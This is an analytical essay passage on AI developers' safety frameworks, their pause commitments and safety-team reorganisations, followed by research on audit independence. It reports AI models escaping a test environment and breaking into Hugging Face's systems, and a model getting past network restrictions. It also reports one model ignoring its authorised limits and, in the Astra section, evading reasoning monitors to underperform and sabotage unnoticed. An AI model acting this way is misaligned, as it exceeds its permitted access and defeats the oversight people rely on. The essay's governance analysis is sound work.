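In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Until then, the policy had consisted of promises to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), presents the new version as a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

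Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a test result would force a company to stop work while its rivals carried on, the people who interpret the result have a strong motive to find it reassuring. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, staff may report a dangerous result more readily if the report won't halt the company's main project.

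The argument is serious, but it counts against every rule that is disruptive to trigger. Hotel staff may be tempted to disconnect a smoke alarm that empties the building at night. An alarm that only messaged the manager would remove the temptation but leave the guests in bed during a fire. Anthropic could instead have dealt with the pressure by letting people without a stake in the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

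Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also gave a competitive reason, telling TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A pause by one developer may do little for safety if the others continue, and could leave the most capable models with less careful companies. But a company that had promised to pause was always going to lose the most by doing so when rivals were close behind. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't accept limits that reduced their returns.

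Anthropic's decision fits that prediction, but a company that had sincerely concluded that the old rule distorted its tests would make the same decision. Gallagher doesn't identify a model that Anthropic would have had to pause under the old text. Version 3.0 is therefore clear evidence that the pledge didn't last, but not that Anthropic abandoned it to release a particular product.

### The Hugging Face incident

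In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Critics argued that OpenAI had broken its framework in two ways.

OpenAI's models may have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Johnston said that a plain reading of the threshold would include these models, but he saw room for dispute. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, and the attack may not have involved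 the most severe kind.

A model can also reach the Critical level, regardless of severity, if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Under this criterion, OpenAI would have had to explain why the attack wasn't new or why Hugging Face wasn't well protected. It didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from the board's safety committee. In August, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level.

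The critics also claimed that a required safeguard had been missing. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, the same level as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. This time the company could hardly say that the models lacked autonomy, because they had reportedly operated on their own for days. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

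OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were employees' use of its models and its largest training runs. It could therefore argue that an evaluation isn't a "large-scale internal deployment" and didn't require the safeguard. If that is right, OpenAI followed its rule, but the rule didn't cover the activity that proved dangerous. Otherwise, the rule was sound and OpenAI failed to apply it.

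OpenAI later wrote that, based on its own retrospective testing, the safeguards it used for released products would have prevented the incident. If the result is correct, OpenAI already had the means to stop the attack but hadn't used them where they were needed.

### The Astra pause

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

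OpenAI then applied its Preparedness Framework to Astra, an upcoming model that hadn't been involved in the incident. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

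OpenAI wrote that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said staff couldn't proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

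But OpenAI paused less than the words "halt further development" suggest. Some Astra training and testing continued because it already met the requirements. OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that it hadn't yet determined that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. The rule also requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, which, read literally, could mean only until someone has written them down. OpenAI went further than that and kept individual projects on hold until they complied.

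It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the framework, because any company whose models had just broken into another company's systems would have had strong reasons to stop and check its security. The decision of 7 August is better evidence of the framework's effect. Astra hadn't attacked anybody, and OpenAI added restrictions because test results had come close to a threshold it had published more than a year earlier.

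One of the new procedures also gives safety staff an advantage that the framework doesn't, because work stops when people are unsure, much as it does when a committee whose approval is required stays silent. If automated monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

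### The Critical designation and the missing update

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the company suspected it had learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore added 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and both attacks succeeded.

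In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before this happened, but it apparently didn't. On 18 August it still wrote that it "will evolve" the document, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the old version. OpenAI didn't break a rule, because it had never promised the update. However, the old version described safeguards for the High level in some detail and left those for the Critical level to be specified later, and the update would have been the natural place to specify them.

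OpenAI described the safeguards in the announcement instead. They had to prevent malicious users from carrying out severe attacks with Astra, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took by itself. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't state in the announcement what results would have been too poor for release, so it could see the results before deciding whether the safeguards were good enough.

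OpenAI announced the Critical designation together with its conclusion that its safeguards were sufficient. The designation itself therefore stopped nothing, although the work leading up to it had caused weeks of delay. The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days".

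OpenAI accepted some commercial costs in how it released Astra. It limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

One finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) casts some doubt on the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring,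 and that Astra was otherwise less likely to break restrictions. A stricter company might have waited for better monitoring, though outsiders know about the weakness because OpenAI published it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post about staged safety reviews. Later in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

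OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the clearest case of a developer giving up a planned product for safety reasons. It also fits the framework, at least if OpenAI considered the model Critical, which seems likely for a successor to Astra. One way to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm is to show that it consistently follows its instructions, and GPT-6.1 Astra didn't. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold it, since few customers want software that ignores the limits they set. The case would be stronger evidence for the framework if the model had been safe enough for customers but had still failed the company's own rules.

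OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. The joint safety board in the GPT-4 case had no comparable way to enforce its decisions. How much power the Control Room gives OpenAI's safety staff depends on whether they can give the instruction themselves or have to ask a manager who wants the work to continue.

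Cost alone doesn't explain when these companies followed their rules. Waiting a week to publish new tests of Deep Think would probably have cost Google less than OpenAI lost through its pauses. OpenAI became stricter only after its models had attacked a real company, which made the danger much harder to dismiss than it had been in February. If that is why OpenAI became stricter, a framework works best once an accident has shown the danger.

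### Telling revision from retreat

A change deserves more suspicion if it benefits a model that is waiting for release. OpenAI published its interpretation of its misalignment rule together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that benefited from it. Changes made further in advance can matter too. Fortune (2025) noted that the April 2025 framework dropped OpenAI's old limit on releasing models with more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI explained that it hadn't used the low and medium levels in practice. Two months later, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, at which the old limit would have started to restrict releases.

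That change may still have been innocent. High-capability models continued to need safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, and the old rules already let leadership decide that safeguards had brought a model down to medium. Developers also learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so the timing can't show whether the change was innocent.

The stated reasons help more if they refer to something the company has learned. OpenAI extended its monitoring in August because the incident had shown that unmonitored tests were dangerous. Anthropic could also have learned Karnofsky's point about pressure from working under its old policy. Competition is a less convincing reason, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Anthropic would have to explain what had changed, for instance that it had expected other companies to make the same promise and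 they hadn't.

Approval matters most when someone who can refuse it doesn't share the company's motive for the change. Anthropic's previous policy came closer to this kind of approval than OpenAI's framework does, because the board had to approve amendments. A new interpretation leaves the text unchanged, so it may need no formal approval, and a critic who only compares successive versions of a framework would miss it.

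The most useful way to check a revised rule is to apply it to past cases. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That rule would have covered both models in the Hugging Face incident, so somebody would probably have received an alert. Anthropic's change looks worse on this test, because it removed the promise to pause when competitors are close, which is when a company would be most tempted to carry on. When OpenAI publishes its rewritten framework, critics can apply it to GPT-5.3-Codex to see whether it would require safeguards against misalignment for a model with High cyber capability but no proven autonomy.

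## Whether reorganising a safety team moves control

A company can change how much power its safety staff have by changing who leads them and whom they report to, without altering its rules. OpenAI has done this repeatedly with its Preparedness team, which it created to test models for catastrophic risks. By August 2026, the company and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the team still existed.

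### The Preparedness team from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and appointed Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Neither the team nor the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) it reported to had the right to stop a release.

In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry to a job on AI reasoning. The company said he would still work on core AI safety, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The team kept its name, its tasks and its place in the framework. But a former senior employee, quoted anonymously in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, thought that nobody else there with a safety role had been "empowered at all". If this one person is right, the team lost most of its influence when Madry changed jobs, even though the only formal change was in who led it.

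Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently put all safety governance under the SAG and spread the preparedness work across several teams. So OpenAI began spreading out the work at least 16 months before the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team.

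The spokesperson also said that the SAG's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was making all the decisions about which safeguards were necessary. The framework OpenAI published the same day left those decisions to leadership. Both accounts could be accurate if leadership nearly always took Agarwal's advice. In that case, she had more control in practice than the framework gave her, but only while leadership kept agreeing with her.

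### A new head and a merger with research

OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness later in 2025, at a salary of $550,000 plus equity. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that Altman promised to work with him "very closely" on changes across the company. That sounds like a job with real influence, although Altman didn't mention any power to delay a release.

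Five months later, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and his interim replacement, Saachi Jain, would report to Mia (Amelia) Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

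The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years. The merger may therefore have removed less independence than the new titles suggest. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says that Scandinaro was still head of Preparedness just after the merger.

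### What OpenAI disputes

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

OpenAI rejected the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat received the same statement. The Next Web put the denial at the top of its article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI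 for comment before publishing, and added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI didn't deny that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for the different risks. The disagreement is over whether these people still form a Preparedness team, which depends partly on what counts as a team. Specialists who share a boss and a purpose can be a team even if they sit in different parts of a company, but someone who had worked in a group with its own head and meetings might reasonably feel that the team had gone.

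OpenAI's statement also answers part of the criticism. The Next Web had objected that no single team now had a complete view, but Jain could have one if all three research leaders report to her. Kalev and colleagues found that diversity programmes worked better where somebody was responsible for the result, and OpenAI could say that Jain fills that role. The statement doesn't show whether she has enough time and staff to compare the risks, or whether she can delay a launch.

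OpenAI hired Scandinaro in February to prepare for severe risks in general. He stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and he may be the research leader for self-improvement whom OpenAI mentioned. If so, by August he was responsible for only one of those risks.

The wider reorganisation can't have started as a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face, because Chen's memo came first. The timing still looked bad because the disclosure was so recent. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. That gives the company a commercial reason to simplify its structure, though not necessarily to weaken its safety work.

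### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

OpenAI had already dissolved a better-known safety team, Superalignment. It announced the team in 2023 to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the work. The team never got that computing power, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete. OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

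Other safety researchers left too. In August, Fortune (2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most work as well as people) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing the safest and most capable systems.

One of Superalignment's leaders was a co-founder of the company, and the company had publicly promised the team resources. If Fortune's report is right, neither was enough to secure the computing power, because other people decided who could use it. A team's share can also shrink without anyone breaking the promise. If a company sets aside 20 percent of its current computing power for safety and then quadruples the total, the safety team's share falls to 5 percent. Regularly published figures on what the team had requested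 and received would have let outsiders check the pledge.

The Preparedness team's work was harder to drop than Superalignment's because the Preparedness Framework requires reports before a release, and somebody has to write them even if the team has gone. Superalignment did long-term research, and a company can usually launch its next product whether or not that research succeeds.

The same distinction between resources and control applies when a company moves staff to safety work. Suppose a developer moves 150 engineers from its products to security, reliability and privacy. This is stronger evidence of commitment than a new job title, because the company gives up features those engineers would have built. The engineers may also fix weaknesses that a small safety team could only report. But they gain no right to stop a release, and the company can move them back when a competitor launches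 something better. Some of the work, especially on reliability, would have been worth doing for commercial reasons anyway.

### What a company gains and loses by spreading the work

A central safety team can add up risks that look tolerable separately. Suppose the specialists for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement each see a 10 percent chance that the safeguards in their area will fail badly. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). Someone who saw all three estimates might object to the launch even if each specialist accepted the 10 percent risk in their own area. A model that can both break into computers and improve itself may also be more dangerous than either specialist expects.

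Safety specialists also find it easier to object when they have a separate team. A specialist who works alone among engineers has to disappoint colleagues she sees every day, and may have to ask the person who wants to launch a product to pass on her objection. In a safety team, she has colleagues who can check her reasoning and a manager whose job is to raise her objection with more senior staff.

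But a central team can be easy to ignore. The Next Web acknowledges that it can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as a way to bring safety staff closer to the engineers. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

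Short release cycles strengthen his argument. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, though the company insisted its practices remained rigorous. If testers have only a few days, someone who has followed the model throughout training will probably learn more than someone who receives it at the end. A tight schedule also gives both less time to persuade anyone to delay the release.

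Having a central team didn't ensure that people inside OpenAI knew the state of the company's safety work. Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

Reorganising also causes problems, even if the new arrangement is better. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation around the time of the Hugging Face attack. While managers are changing, an engineer who wants to raise a warning may not know who can act on it.

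Frequent changes also make it harder for a programme to gain control over time. In Tilcsik's agency, the staff who believed in formal budgeting needed time to rise into positions where they could enforce it. Scandinaro had led Preparedness for about five months when it reportedly ended. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, lasted 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees then moved to other teams.

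### Facts that would show where control went

Whether the new arrangement strengthened or weakened OpenAI's safety staff depends on details that an organisation chart usually leaves out.

| What to find out | Sign of lost control | Sign of gained control |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the risk report | The manager responsible for the launch | A safety specialist who can refuse |
| Who sets that person's pay and priorities | Someone with a launch date to meet | Someone with no stake in the date |
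| Where objections go | Each team keeps its own | One record covers every risk and reaches the board |
| What happens at the next threshold | The launch goes ahead despite objections | An objection changes or delays it |

OpenAI hasn't said who now signs the internal reports. David Robinson led the writing of the public safety reports for 12 launches, then resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company in The Atlantic. He thought OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. If Robinson is right, giving a safety specialist the final signature would help only if she could take longer than the launch schedule allows.

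The reporting line is clearer. Jain answers to Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety, so she can settle disputes between the two. Glaese came from alignment work and backed the stricter security requirements in August, so she may well side with the safety staff. But her successor could have different priorities, and the same reporting line would then put the safety staff at a disadvantage.

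The SAG is the natural place to bring objections together. Spreading the testers across the company doesn't change its right to advise, but it makes the SAG depend on more people to report problems. Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, although her one-year term may already have ended. The Associated Press reported that the company also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, who then wrote to several of its oversight groups. A common record would be especially useful to those groups because it would preserve objections after the people who made them had left.

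As for the next threshold, OpenAI held back parts of its work on Astra in August, about a week after it had reportedly disbanded the team. This is weak evidence for the new arrangement, because staff had probably done much of the testing under the old one. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in September is better evidence. By then, the research leaders had apparently been in place for nearly two months, and the company could still give up a planned release. However, OpenAI hasn't said who insisted on either decision. If the research leaders did, the company kept its ability to stop, but the safety staff may not have gained any control.

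Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced in October that he was coming back because safety had to become "a central priority", according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to help decide how the pace of AI progress should affect the company's strategy. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) notes that neither man gave Madry's formal title. Madry could have more influence as Pachocki's adviser than Scandinaro had as head of Preparedness, but because his role hasn't been published, outsiders can't tell which decisions he is supposed to see.

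## How decoupling is detected, and why audits miss it

Job titles and organisation charts don't reveal who can stop a launch, so finding out requires evidence that the organisation didn't produce for show. Researchers and investigators have several methods, but most require records that only the organisation holds. Outsiders therefore often rely on an auditor to see the records or take measurements for them. The organisation usually chooses and pays that auditor, and in the best-documented case the auditors falsified a large share of their results.

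### Ways to find a gap

The easiest method is to compare an organisation's announcements with its later actions, as Westphal and Zajac did with share buy-backs. A researcher lists the organisation's dated promises and checks whether it kept them. This works only for promises specific enough to check, such as "We will hire ten safety inspectors by June" rather than "We will strengthen our safety culture". The comparison also doesn't show why a promise was broken. A company that hired only four inspectors may have lost interest or been unable to find the other six.

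An investigator can also start from an outcome and trace the decisions that led to it. Investigators do this after accidents when they ask who knew about the danger, who could have stopped the work, and whether anybody tried. But accident inquiries are limited because they begin with failures. A warning that stands out after an explosion may have been one of 200 similar memos that month, and there is no inquiry when such a memo leads to a repair. Investigators can correct for this by also tracing decisions that ended well. For example, if a launch slipped by a month and the safety team had objected a week before the delay, the team may have caused it. The team probably didn't if the only earlier document is a supplier's letter about late parts.

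Where an organisation logs objections, a researcher can count how many changed a decision. The software company's release committee lost all five of its disputes. But a count gives every objection equal weight, so a better log would record what the committee asked for and what it got. Otherwise, a committee that asked for a three-month delay and got a new paragraph in the user manual could be counted as having won.

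Budgets and reporting lines show who could punish the safety staff for objecting. Changes in a budget are often more informative than its size, because a large and steady budget can pay for reports that nobody reads. A cut that spares other teams is especially suspicious if it comes shortly after the safety reviewers delayed a launch. Researchers should also check what a team received, not just what it was promised, since OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team would have looked impressive in a list of budgets.

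Confidential interviews can uncover what no document records, such as an objection somebody decided not to make. Specific questions such as "When did you last ask for a delay, and what happened?" work better than general ones such as "Does the company take safety seriously?" because they are harder to answer with a slogan. An interviewer can also ask a safety specialist and a product manager separately about the same launch and compare their accounts. But the people who agree to talk may have a grievance or a loyalty, and non-disclosure agreements prevent others from talking, as Ali and colleagues found when they approached ethics workers.

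These methods mostly depend on what people inside the organisation wrote down or remember. With independent measurement, somebody who has no stake in the result takes their own measurements and compares them with what the organisation reported. This can also reveal a gap between means and ends, which a log of objections can't. An engineer can sample the smoke from a chimney, but it is difficult to find something to measure when the concern is a catastrophe that an AI model hasn't yet caused.

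### Twenty approvals in a row

An outsider may know only that a safety committee has approved 20 releases in a row. In an example with invented figures, a committee with real control blocks 10 percent of releases and a nominal one blocks none. If the cases are independent, the committee with real control would approve 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the twentieth power), while the nominal one always would. The nominal committee is therefore about 8 times as likely to produce this record.

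The odds that the committee is nominal also depend on how common nominal committees are, so they aren't necessarily 8 to 1. Someone who thought one committee in five was nominal would start with odds of 4 to 1 against. After 20 approvals, the odds would be about 2 to 1 in favour, or roughly 67 percent.

The calculation is very sensitive to the 10 percent block rate. Suppose product teams know that the committee is strict, so they withdraw weak releases before the review. The committee still has real control, but it now blocks only 1 percent of what reaches it. It would approve 20 releases in a row about 82 percent of the time, so 20 approvals would favour "nominal" by only 1.2 to 1 and should hardly change an outsider's mind. Evidence as strong as in the first case would require about 210 approvals in a row, which would take more than ten years at 20 releases a year.

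A long run of approvals is least informative about the committees that product teams take most seriously. A single refusal doesn't prove that a committee has real control either, since a company can let its committee stop a minor product that no executive cared about.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

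On paper, the safeguards were strict. An audit team needed four people with relevant degrees, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. They estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and most of the plants made textiles. At these prices, at least some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had never taken.

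Duflo and colleagues then worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
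- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers two measurements of the same pollution, one from an auditor the plant paid and one from someone with no reason to please the plant.

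The auditors reported that 7 percent of their readings for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke were over the legal limit, while the independent engineers found 59 percent over it. The auditors also reported 73 percent of readings in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19 percent.

Readings can cluster just under a limit without being falsified, because a plant that wants to save money may clean its smoke just enough to comply. Only the second set of measurements ruled out this explanation. The audits hid some good performance as well as bad. The engineers found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure slightly under the limit cost less than measuring a low one properly.

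Outsiders can look for similar clusters in AI developers' results. One score just under a limit, such as the 49 percent a Grok model got on an honesty test where xAI's limit was 50, proves nothing. If a developer's models repeatedly scored just under the limit, it would be worth having someone else repeat the test.

Under the new system, someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked the auditors, and they were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so better firms joining the experiment can't explain the result.

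Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave plants slightly above it less reason to change. Part of the average difference also came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

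The new system reduced false reporting without ending it. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, where the engineers found 14 percent. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Audit firms with a recently checked client also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that those plants could be checked too.

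Before the experiment, the audit system had problems beyond bad measurements. The regulator considered the audit reports useless and reviewed most of them as a formality. Industry had gone to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up, and lost. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, yet it continued, which makes it a clear example of the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described.

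More honest audits probably helped because the regulator was willing to punish plants when it trusted the evidence. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants. An accurate report to a board that never overrules its chief executive would achieve much less. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Pollution is unusually easy to check, since a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment.

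### Who pays for factory inspections, and who carries them out

Research on working conditions also supports the finding about payment. Multinational companies commonly require their suppliers to meet labour standards, and many hire "social auditors" to inspect the factories. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard.

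*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all from one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had inspected the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

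The payment result is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the study didn't randomly assign who paid. Well-run factories may be more willing to pay for their own inspections, and they would have fewer violations to report. A count of reported violations also can't show how many the auditors missed. But the study covers far more places than the Gujarat experiment, and other research points the same way. Short and colleagues cite studies in which private auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services. Giving companies a wider choice of auditors could therefore make audits worse.

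More surprisingly, auditors who had visited a factory before reported fewer problems, although they should have had a better idea of where to look. Short and colleagues suggest that a returning auditor may concentrate on what she noticed last time, and may gradually come to see problems as the managers do. The factory may also have fixed what she found on her first visit. If familiarity does make auditors lenient, organisations face a difficult choice between an outsider who understands the work and one who has no personal ties there. The same problem will arise with evaluators who spend months inside an AI developer.

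Training and the make-up of the team, which have less to do with money, can leave even an honest auditor's report incomplete. Less experienced teams reported fewer violations, which was not the obvious result, since earlier studies of government inspectors had described newcomers as the ones who cite every small fault. All-male teams may miss some violations because, for example, women working in a factory are less willing to tell a man about harassment, though other explanations are possible.

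Finding a violation doesn't fix it. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) examined whether codes of conduct and monitoring go together with better labour standards. They identified several conditions that make improvement more likely, so the value of an inspection programme seems to depend partly on its surroundings.

### Members and non-members of Responsible Care

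The American chemical industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, at first without outside auditors. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the decade. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities and have certain specialists but didn't specify how much they had to cut pollution.

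Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled any for this by the time King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

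King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that American factories above a certain size must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that estimate.

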